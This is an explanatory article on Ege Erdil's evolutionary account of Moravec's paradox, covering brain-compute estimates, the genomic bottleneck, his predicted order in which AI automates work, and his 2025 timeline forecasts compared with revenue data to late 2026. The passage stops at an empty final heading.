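# Ege Erdil's evolutionary account of Moravec's paradox and the order in which AI automates work

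## Moravec's observation of 1988 and the comparison of brains with computers

Ege Erdil is a former researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence (AI). In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay of 27 December 2024, he argued that AI will automate some kinds of work much later than others, and that evolution helps predict the order. He argued that the hardest skills to automate are those that natural selection has improved longest and most strongly, namely perception and the control of movement. He expected AI to automate mathematics, programming and other abstract work earlier.

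The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The paradox is that formal reasoning is often easy for computers while perception and movement are hard, which is the reverse of what people expect. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, two other AI pioneers, made similar observations in the 1980s.

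### The observation in dates

Moravec had seen the contrast in the laboratory. He recounts in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 researchers had written programs that could play checkers well, do calculus and find proofs in geometry and logic. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. The Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels controlled by a mainframe, was little better at moving around. Moravec reports in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that it moved a metre at a time and needed about 15 minutes of computation before each move. Crossing a large room took about five hours, which was as long as its batteries lasted. A later robot at Carnegie Mellon took just under an hour.

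Computers overtook people at arithmetic first. They could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, and in 1989 a program calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places. William Shanks spent several years on the longest calculation by hand, which he finished in 1873. It ran to 707 digits, of which only the first 527 were correct. Chess followed, and by 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best players, though a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable, according to Moravec.

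Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and critic of the paradox, dates the breakthrough in computers' ability to recognise objects in photographs to 2012 or 2013 in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. That date is hard to reconcile with an evolutionary explanation, since sight is far older than speech, yet fluent chatbots arrived later. However, chatbots did arrive before autonomous robots, as Erdil pointed out in 2024.

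Household robots have long fallen short of expectations. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, written ten years after *Mind Children*, Moravec (1998) called their absence the one big exception to a good record of near-term projections. He now hoped for small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and multipurpose machines by 2010. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that loads a dishwasher. In January 2026, Narayanan listed robots that fold clothes among the open questions.

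### Moravec's explanation and Erdil's objection to it

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, humans and their ancestors had to see and move well to survive, and this competition left large parts of the brain efficiently organised for both. Rational thought of the kind that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised by comparison. People overlook their skill at seeing and moving because every human and most animals share it, and they overrate their reasoning because, as Moravec put it, "until recently we had no competition to show us up". He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem-proving, and roughly a million times less capable at perceiving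 and acting in the real world.

Erdil thinks that this captures something important but makes too much of age. Basic communication is also an old skill, since animals exchanged signals long before humans existed. Yet computers pass information to one another far faster than any two humans can, which would be surprising if age alone made a skill hard to reproduce. The comparison is narrow, and Erdil restricts it to bandwidth, because moving data quickly is different from understanding what a speaker means. Still, the example is enough to show that age isn't the only factor, and Erdil also considers how strongly selection rewarded improvement.

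### Counting the brain's operations

The evolutionary argument rests on a comparison of how much calculation brains and computers do. If the amounts are roughly equal, something else must explain why brains remain ahead at some skills. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

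Erdil calculates the brain's processing power from the number of its synapses and how often they fire. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, connected by about 100 trillion (1e14) synapses. He treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one operation, which multiplies a signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a running total. He estimates that synapses fire 1 to 100 times a second on average. This gives 1e14 to 1e16 operations per second (FLOP/s), similar to the raw processing power of a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

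A person lives through about a billion seconds (1e9) before the age of 30, so a brain that runs at 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s performs 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP in that time. Erdil treats this total as the brain's training compute, the term for all the operations that go into training an AI system. Training a system can take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, needs about 1e10 FLOP for one picture, but training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

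Erdil then argues by elimination that the brain must have better algorithms than AI systems for some tasks. He and his colleagues at Epoch AI trace differences in performance between AI systems to compute, data and algorithms. The leading systems of 2024 used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so they would have been superhuman at every task if their algorithms had matched the brain's. Yet they were not superhuman at every task. The brain clearly has worse algorithms for other tasks, since many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy.

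Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by another method (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). He took the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and asked what a computer would need to do the same job. The retina sends signals for about a million points of an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the whole brain comes to about 1e14 instructions per second. In *Mind Children* he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got a tenth of that. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*).

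The table compares these estimates with others and multiplies each by a billion seconds. Two of the others come from later surveys. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the figure that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used in 1999 to predict human-level AI for 2029, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's work on simulating brains. Joseph Carlsmith's range comes from a long investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Erdil recommends.

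| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Over a billion seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 1e12 | 1e21 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neurons | 1e13 | 1e22 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 1e14 | 1e23 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections times signalling rate | about 1e16 | about 1e25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation at three levels of detail | 1e18, 1e22 or 1e25 | 1e27, 1e31 or 1e34 |
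| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly signals through synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 |
| Erdil, 2024 | Signals through synapses | 1e14 to 1e16 | 1e23 to 1e25 |

(Carlsmith credits the 1988 book with 1e14. Moravec's own account puts that figure ten years later.)

Erdil's estimate falls well within Carlsmith's range, but the two rest on different assumptions. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), argues that neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, well below the rate that Erdil and many others assume. With that rate and one operation per firing, Erdil's calculation would give 1e13 to 1e14. Carlsmith reaches 1e17 by assuming more synapses and allowing as many as 100 operations per signal, in case the real process is more complicated than one multiplication.

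Moravec's method has its own weakness, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, although Carlsmith doubts that all that computation is necessary.

The estimates also measure different things. Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to reproduce the brain's biological workings in a computer. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does by any method, given the right software. He thought 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not suffice and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed, but stressed that the science is far from settled. An error of about a factor of ten matters little for Erdil's argument, but with an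 error of a factor of a million, the brain's lead might come simply from doing more computation, and the inference that it has better algorithms would fail.

### What a genome can hold

If the brain's lead lies in its algorithms, natural selection is their obvious source. But selection can pass on its results only through the genome, which is small. If the strength of each connection takes one byte (eight bits) to record, the brain's 1e14 connections need 100 terabytes (TB). The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes (MB).

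The genome information bottleneck is the argument that the human genome is far too small to store the brain's connection strengths, so a person must learn most of them. Erdil's essay gives the genome's size as 400 MB, a little over half the larger estimate, without a derivation. The argument holds with either figure, because the connections need about 130,000 times the larger and 250,000 times the smaller. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with brains, and humans share a significant portion of it with plants.

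Zador had made the same argument in 2019 under the name "genomic bottleneck", but he counted only the information needed to specify which neurons connect to which, not the strengths of the connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would take 3.7e15 bits, or about 460 TB. The problem does not arise in very simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose genome has ample room for a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

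Erdil concludes that the human genome can hold only higher-level instructions, which specify the brain's architecture, its training algorithm and some basic instincts. In AI terms, hundreds of millions of years of selection therefore correspond to designing the learner rather than to one very long training run. A training run sets the connection strengths of a particular network, and evolution had no way to pass those on, so each brain had to be trained by a lifetime of experience. Zador describes the same arrangement as two nested loops, an outer loop of evolution that repeats once a generation and an inner loop of learning within a single life.

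Zador nevertheless drew nearly the opposite lesson from it, arguing that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Selection should favour innate behaviour, because an animal that performs well at birth is more likely to live long enough to breed. Learning is useful mainly where the surroundings change too fast for instinct. Because of the bottleneck, the genome cannot list every connection, but it can hold a short set of wiring rules that produces a working skill.

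Zador and his colleagues later tested whether such compression is possible. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to read handwritten digits. They also trained a much smaller network, 322 times more compact, to generate those strengths, much as a genome directs the growth of a brain. A large network built from the small one's output read 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. An ordinary network begins at 10%, which is chance, and reaches about 98% after training. Performance fell back to chance when the researchers shuffled the generated connections, so it depended on their particular arrangement. The researchers tried to transfer the head start from digits to pictures of clothing, but failed. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*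 (2026) extends the main result to recurrent networks, in which signals loop back, and reports that strict compression did not impair performance on two test tasks.

The highest compression that Shuvaev and colleagues report for the digits is 1,038-fold, and accuracy before training dropped to 79% at that level. A human genome would need more than a hundred times as much compression. Still, the experiments show that a small genome can carry both a specific skill and a general ability to learn. Humans probably depend on learning more than any other animal, given their long immaturity, but they too start with some abilities. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, though they have to learn whose faces they are.

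Erdil's total of 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP covers only the computation within one lifetime. It leaves out any ancestral experience compressed into the genome, so it may understate what an AI system without that inheritance would need. But the omission is probably largest for seeing and moving, which selection had the longest time to shape, and this fits his view that these skills will be the hardest for machines to match.

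## Erdil's argument, December 2024 to April 2025

The brain is better than AI systems at some tasks and worse at others. In his December 2024 essay, Erdil proposes that the brain should have better algorithms for tasks where there was both enough time and selection pressure for those algorithms to evolve.

This argument had only recently become possible, because before 2022 or 2023 a lack of computation could explain why AI systems lagged behind the brain. When Erdil published his Epoch AI essay in March 2025, the largest AI training runs had exceeded his estimate of the brain's training compute for only about two years. He wrote in the essay that the brain's amount of computation, a lifetime's worth of data and a training algorithm much smaller than 100 MB should be enough to build a network that can do any mental task a person can do. Of these three, AI developers lacked only the algorithm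 for most tasks.

### Old skills that helped animals reproduce

Age matters because natural selection is slow. Resistance to antibiotics is extremely valuable to bacteria, yet even in a laboratory, resistant individuals can take hundreds of generations to predominate. Hundreds of human generations are thousands of years. Abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, so selection has had time to improve it somewhat, but far less than sight or movement.

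For evolution to have refined an old skill, being better at it must also have helped the animal. Erdil again uses the example of basic communication, which probably faced little selection before human culture took off, because an animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly. The general reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees may be useful, but it is too new for evolution to have refined it much. Perception and movement are both old and valuable, so Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best there, supported by the eyes, ears and rest of the body.

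Erdil gives no rule for weighing an ability's age against the strength of selection for it. Such a rule would help with language, which he counts as new, because selection for language may have been strong but brief.

Hundreds of millions of extra years of evolution help only if there is a better design to find. If evolution had reached the best possible design for vision early on, the later years would have added nothing. Erdil takes the poor performance of AI systems at some tasks as a sign that better designs do exist, but he calls this evidence less than decisive. It is also somewhat circular, since the poor performance is what he set out to explain.

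Training data is the other factor in his forecast. A system with worse algorithms can still match people if it learns from far more examples than anyone meets in a lifetime. Both factors helped chatbots become fluent, because language is a recent skill in evolutionary terms and the internet holds enormous amounts of text. Erdil expected AI to automate next the tasks that are similarly recent but lack good data. Developers could make up for the shortage with better datasets, artificially generated examples and improved algorithms. The order of automation therefore depends both on how far behind AI's algorithms are, which can be predicted from a skill's evolutionary history, and on how easily data can make up the difference.

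### The gap between typical and best performers

Nobody can directly measure how much selection a skill has faced, so Erdil proposed a rough substitute, the variance signal. If the best people are far better than the typical person after equal training time, selection has probably not optimised the skill much, and AI should automate it early. Erdil wrote that one mathematician might be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's.

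This also explains why the paradox seems strange. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. They therefore think chess is harder than language and language is harder than controlling their muscles, but in Erdil's view the reverse is true.

Erdil gave a numerical example in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast of 28 March 2025 with his Epoch AI colleague Matthew Barnett. A lead of 400 Elo points in chess means that the stronger player should score ten times as many points as the weaker one. A middling club player is rated about 1200 and a world champion about 2800, so the champion should score 10,000 times as many points. Computers needed about a 100,000-fold gain from compute and software progress to climb from the lower level to the higher. People span the same range with brains that differ little in size or energy use. Erdil concluded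 that natural selection had never optimised people for chess, which left room for wide differences from genes, upbringing or culture. The amount of food people need to survive, by contrast, varies by far less than a factor of 100,000.

Barnett gave assembling IKEA furniture as an example of a skill with a narrow range. Most people can do it, and he suspected that those who do it slowly mainly get tired of it.

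Two readers debated the idea in the comments on a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stuart Buck denied that there was any paradox. He argued that walking and speaking seem easy only because nobody remembers learning them from scratch in the first years of life. Vasco Grilo replied that people call a skill easy if they are likely to master it with some effort, and that almost everyone learns to walk well in a normal upbringing. Buck then pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose level hardly anyone could reach however much they trained.

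Grilo answered that most of gymnastics and basketball is not ancient, whereas walking and running are. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and a random 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine, which is 4.5 times as long. But a random person with 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best chess players. If a factor of 100,000 is worth 1,600 points, as Erdil's figures imply, a factor of 4.5 is worth about 200, which leaves the club player almost 1,400 points behind the champion. This check is rough because people don't think like chess programs and part of the factor of 100,000 came from better software.

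The variance signal requires equal training time, but neither comparison meets that condition. The marathon runner has trained for years and the walker has not, so the gap in running would be smaller after equal training, which supports Grilo's argument. But a chess champion has also practised far more than a club player, which must explain some of the 100,000-fold gap. Running times also depend on hearts and lungs, so a narrow range may reflect the limits of the body rather than a well-designed brain.

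Buck's example of gymnasts is harder to answer. If modern sports don't count because they are modern, then plumbing and surgery shouldn't count as old skills either, yet Erdil expects AI to automate them late. If plumbing and surgery count as old because they depend on ancient abilities to see and handle things, then so does basketball, where the gap between the best players and the rest is huge. Erdil wrote that the variance signal doesn't always work well and should be one signal among many.

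In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that the paradox looks true because AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. This objection is stronger against the popular version of the paradox than against Erdil's, because Erdil predicts when AI will match people, and people have no evolved advantage at predicting stock prices for a machine to overcome. But testing his version properly would require a measure of selection that doesn't depend on how well AI performs, and the variance signal is the only one he offers.

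### The predicted order

Erdil's list gives an order without dates. He expected AI to automate the following work "partially or fully" before other tasks in the economy.

| Work that AI should automate early | Erdil's reasons | Obstacles he named |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | New skill, little direct selection, large gaps between typical and best researchers | Little high-quality data, though paid experts and synthetic data can probably fix this |
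| Software engineering roles | New skill, abundant data on sites such as GitHub, substantial gaps between engineers | None |
| Novels, music, digital art and other art that needs no physical skill or human artist | No older than language, of little use for reproduction, abundant data, large gaps between artists | None |
| Substantial parts of high-level management, mainly those that managers can do remotely | Very new skill that people are bad at, massive differences between managers | Social and legal reasons to keep people in charge, severe lack of data |

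For management he expected AI to make people much more productive rather than to take over their positions.

He expected jobs that demand a lot of perception and sensorimotor skill, such as those of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, to resist automation until AI had automated the tasks in the table. He stressed that these are not the same as jobs done in person. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but their jobs don't require complex perception or movement. He also left both jobs off the early list, so their place in the order is unclear.

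The prediction about science contradicted some economists. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to automation by language models. In the Epoch AI essay of March 2025, Erdil argued that tasks requiring scientific reasoning should be more exposed to AI in general, because people are unlikely to have very efficient algorithms for such reasoning. He thought forecasters relied too heavily on what AI could already do. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng drew up a table of AI's important abilities that had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

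### Agency joins the late group

Agency, which the December essay does not mention, was central to Erdil's view by March 2025. It is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and adapt the plan when circumstances change. In their podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed why models that excelled at mathematics still did so little of the economy's work. Barnett said that people admire mathematics because few can do it, and overlook the ordinary abilities on which most jobs depend. Erdil replied that those abilities are probably also harder to automate, because evolution is likely to have optimised them more. By the same variance signal, carrying out plans should be hard for a machine because nearly everyone can carry out a simple one.

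His main example was Claude, Anthropic's AI model, playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave, although it had read enough guides to tell a human player the way. When something unexpected happened in a game, models often concluded that the game was broken rather than that they had made a mistake. Erdil said he had no good explanation for this.

He also described two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who studies the limitations of language models. In one, a model had to find a password in a row of numbered files, and each command cost a dollar. The rules stated that if a file was empty, all lower-numbered files were too, so the password had to be in the last file. Even reasoning models opened files at random. In the other, the password was in one of ten files, chosen at random, and was worth three dollars, while opening a file cost one. Finding it would cost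 about five dollars on average, so the best choice was not to play. The models usually played and lost money. Erdil argued that the models lacked common sense, since the puzzles were too short for poor memory over long tasks to explain the failures.

Erdil applied the evolutionary explanation to agency after models had already failed at it, so their failures don't confirm a prediction. He also thought data might be enough to fix the problem, and saw a more than 80% chance that existing models could easily become competent agents if someone from the future supplied a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of models making and following plans. No such data existed, and he did not know what it would cost to generate. If he was right, the delay in automating agency depends more on that cost than on how long ago agency evolved.

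### Do animals make plans?

Three weeks later Erdil defended the extension in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). He appeared with Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company, had doubts about the argument. He said that an animal can't book a flight or do remote work, and that humans stand apart because they can make a long-term plan and carry it out, even in a desert or tundra for which evolution did not prepare them. If the ability to plan evolved that recently, he argued, then by Erdil's reasoning AI should master it soon.

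Erdil replied that animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, including sophisticated movement and the pursuit of long-term goals. He thought an AI system with animals' abilities might already be artificial general intelligence. In his view, humans surpassed other animals because of culture and language. An animal has to learn almost everything from its own experience, whereas people can learn much more efficiently from what others say and do. As this became possible, selection for learning from others grew stronger.

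Patel objected that evolution had instilled the animals' goals. He said a lion can stalk a gazelle but would struggle to hunt lizards if it were put in the Sahara. Erdil answered that the genome has little room for such knowledge, and that a human without relevant training would do only slightly better than the lion. The first part of this answer is weak because a small genome can hold the wiring rules for a complicated innate skill, as Zador's examples of spiders and mice show. Earlier in the interview, Patel had cited AI's victories in the strategy game *StarCraft* as examples of long-term agency, and Erdil had dismissed them because the game is a narrow environment. By the same standard, a lion's hunting may be too narrow to count as agency if it is mostly innate.

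Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, called the comparison between the lion and the untrained human absurd and said that if animals can pursue long-term goals, language models can too. He also argued that culture solves a problem AI systems don't have, since people die and can pass on only a little of what they know, while an AI system can keep everything. But this doesn't refute Erdil's main claim, because language models learn from the written record of human culture and so may have acquired the recent part of human ability while still lacking an older part that animals share. They disagree about whether flexible planning belongs to that older part, and neither offered a measurement.

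Erdil said he would change his mind if models improved rapidly on a trustworthy test of agency, or played *Pokémon* games competently without having seen a guide to them. Besiroglu wanted to see a model finish an arbitrary game released after its training before changing his.

### Jobs that need both kinds of skill

Agency makes the December list harder to interpret. Running a company consists largely of pursuing goals and revising plans, yet Erdil had listed substantial parts of management among the work AI would automate early. He could reply that he meant only the analytical parts, although one of his reasons was that senior managers differ enormously in how well they lead a company, which includes carrying out its plans. Judging by variance, one would therefore expect agency to be automated early if one compares chief executives, but late if one compares ordinary people doing errands.

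The same problem is more serious for software engineering, because Erdil had listed whole roles. In the April interview he said that much of the work involves a very large body of code and vague instructions, and that AI systems were not that good at coding in absolute terms. Besiroglu noted that the best model at programming contests, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, was not the best at helping people write code. The two skills usually go together in people, which makes contest results a good guide to a human programmer's ability, but they go together less reliably in AI systems.

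Erdil revised his view of AI research in the same way. In December he had predicted that AI would automate its abstract parts early. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published on 26 April, argues that automating the whole job should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. *Most AI value will come from broad automation* explains that most of a researcher's tasks depend on agency, on combining text with images and other inputs, or on keeping track of a long project. The December and April claims can both be true, but the December prediction is then much less useful for forecasting which jobs AI will automate, because AI could master the reasoning early and still be unable to replace the researcher.

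The April essay also gives rough figures for how AI's speed advantage shrinks across tasks. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at agentic tasks such as those of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from online sources. Erdil saw this as the pattern Moravec's paradox predicts. However, the newer systems generate long chains of reasoning before they answer or act, so the figures partly reflect developers' design choices.

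### Skills too new for evolution to have shaped

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a different difficulty in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He accepted that evolution may have helped people a great deal with sight, hearing and movement. He said that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But people also learn mathematics and coding quickly and reliably, and evolution can't have prepared them specifically for either. This suggested to Sutskever that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

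Sutskever was talking about learning rather than performance. He and Patel agreed that models were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, but worse at learning them. Erdil can accept this, since in his account abundant data makes up for a worse algorithm. But it means that an evolutionarily recent skill could resist automation for a long time if examples are scarce. Conversely, Sutskever thought that robots could become dexterous with huge amounts of simulated training, even though they seemed far from learning new skills in the real world as quickly as people do.

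The genome information bottleneck gives Sutskever's view some support. If people have to learn most of what their brains store, much of the brain's advantage may come from a general learning method that works for both chess and walking. Erdil holds that the brain uses several algorithms of differing quality. His view is compatible with Sutskever's if evolution improved both the general method and the special equipment for seeing and moving. But if the general method matters most, a single discovery could help AI with old and new skills at once, and the order Erdil predicted might hold only until someone makes that discovery.

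## Forecasts of 2025 for dates and economic growth

Moravec's paradox gives the order in which AI automates work, but no dates. In March and April 2025, Erdil proposed dates, first by estimating how hard it would be to find algorithms as good as the brain's, and then by extrapolating how much the world spends on AI.

### Forecasting from the difficulty of tasks

In his March essay for Epoch AI, Erdil compared two ways of forecasting AI. Economists usually extrapolate from what AI can already do. In 2012, for instance, Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far they had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and their answers implied the rest would take a century or more. The alternative is to estimate a task's difficulty from the brain's resources, the available training data and how hard it is to tell a system how well it has done. Erdil accepted that extrapolation is often more reliable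 for tasks AI can already do to some degree. But he thought it fails for tasks AI can't yet do, and he expected most of the future economic gains to come from those.

Erdil's most recent example of the mistake was a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from an estimate that language models could automate 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, and assumed that automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of these tasks by 15%, productivity on them rises by 17.6%, which adds about 0.8% to the productivity of the whole economy. Erdil considered this reasonable for a technology that amounted to better language models, but the calculation leaves out every task that AI learns to do later.

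Erdil's own forecast was about algorithms, the one thing he thought developers still lacked for most tasks. Evolution found the brain's algorithms, and he took 1e45 FLOP as a thermodynamic limit on the useful computation evolution could have performed. He estimated that people had used 1e26 to 1e30 FLOP so far. He didn't know how much more computation the search for algorithms would need, so he spread the probability evenly in log space, which makes every tenfold increase equally likely to be the one that succeeds.

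There are 15 tenfold steps between 1e30 and 1e45. Erdil expected total computation to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three steps, so the chance of finding the right algorithms is 3/15, or 20%. He halved this because the model might be wrong, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The 20% depends on where the range begins and ends. Starting at 1e26 lowers it to 16%, while ending at 1e40 raises it to 30%, and Erdil did think the search should need much less than 1e45. He also expected the true probability to be significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation and can spread the cost of training across all copies of a system. The calculation can't predict when AI will acquire any particular skill, because it treats the brain's algorithms as a single package, and Moravec's paradox implies that developers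 will match some of them much sooner than others.

### Twenty years to full automation of remote work

On 26 April, Erdil gave a median forecast of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, meaning that it can do every job a person could in principle do from a computer at home. He gave a 30% chance of this happening within ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus still allowed for more than a century.

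Erdil used revenue to estimate how close AI was to automating remote work, because no benchmark measured this. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces a quarter of the world's output, which suggests about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs, and treated that figure as the annual revenue at which AI would have automated all remote work.

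He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and other technology companies. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

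His precedent for a slowdown was the internet industry. Its worldwide revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. He wrote that the exact figure of 30% affected the date, but that any slowdown would lead to a forecast of multiple decades.

Erdil's use of extrapolation is consistent with his warning against it seven weeks earlier, because revenue can grow through new abilities as well as old ones. The threshold is a weaker part of the argument. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of the present cost, its revenue might be only $2 trillion. Erdil's figure makes most sense if AI costs about as much as the people it replaces, which Moravec's paradox gave him a reason to expect.

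AI's advantage over people in speed and cost is largest in arithmetic, smaller in translation, and smaller still in agentic work. The last tasks AI learns should be those at which the brain is most efficient. Erdil therefore expected that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people doing the same work.

He used this to check the date. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, all human brains together perform about 1e25 FLOP/s. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4e21 FLOP/s, equal to four million brains. If chip prices kept falling at the usual rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about 1e26 FLOP/s in 20 years, ten times the human total. This comparison is conservative, since it counts every brain in the world and only some people do remote work. It is also uncertain, because Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s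 per brain puts the human total anywhere from 1e23 to 1e27 FLOP/s.

Erdil considered the objection that AI workers have advantages people lack, such as being trained once and then run as many copies. He replied that these advantages already existed and had not made AI unusually productive. The industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 chip or equivalent, roughly the same as the world's output per person. Revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release, even though the models had become much more capable.

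He expected faster economic growth to take longer still. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median for US growth above 5% a year at about 2055 to 2060. In their Epoch AI podcast, Barnett gave a median of 20 years or slightly more for growth of 30%, but only 10 to 15 years, or less, for AI capable of producing it. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that such AI would lead to that growth.

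### Revenue since the forecast

The slowdown has not yet happened. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $463 billion at an annual rate. This was 103% more than a year earlier. Annualised revenue rose by $78 billion in that quarter, almost four times the $20 billion of the earlier linear trend.

The table compares Erdil's three paths with the same calculations from October 2026. On the middle path, the next doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before.

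| Growth of Nvidia's revenue | Time to $20 trillion from April 2025 | Time from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage rate | 7 to 8 years | About 5 years |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | About 20 years | About 14 years |
| Constant $20 billion a quarter | Centuries | About 240 years |

Nvidia is therefore on or slightly ahead of the fastest path, which leads to 2032. But a slowdown that began now would put the date around 2041, so the forecast depends mainly on whether growth slows in the coming years. Nvidia's sales also reflect what its customers hope to earn from AI, and they may earn less.

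The revenue of AI developers is closer to the value of the work itself, and it has grown faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The total is imprecise because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

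Most forecasters expected less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Erdil cited as an example of short timelines, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

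Even so, $105 billion is only about 0.5% of Erdil's threshold. If it tripled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in a little under five years. You and Bye doubt that such growth can simply continue, and suggest coding agents may have caused a temporary surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023. The companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though the dates and amounts are too uncertain to prove a slowdown. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

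Erdil's forecast allowed for this much growth, since he gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance. The past 18 months make the faster path more likely, but they cover less than a tenth of his 20-year timeline. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* includes him in a chart of forecasters' changing views up to April 2026. Its commentary mentions no revision by him, but everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

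### Whether AI will automate research first

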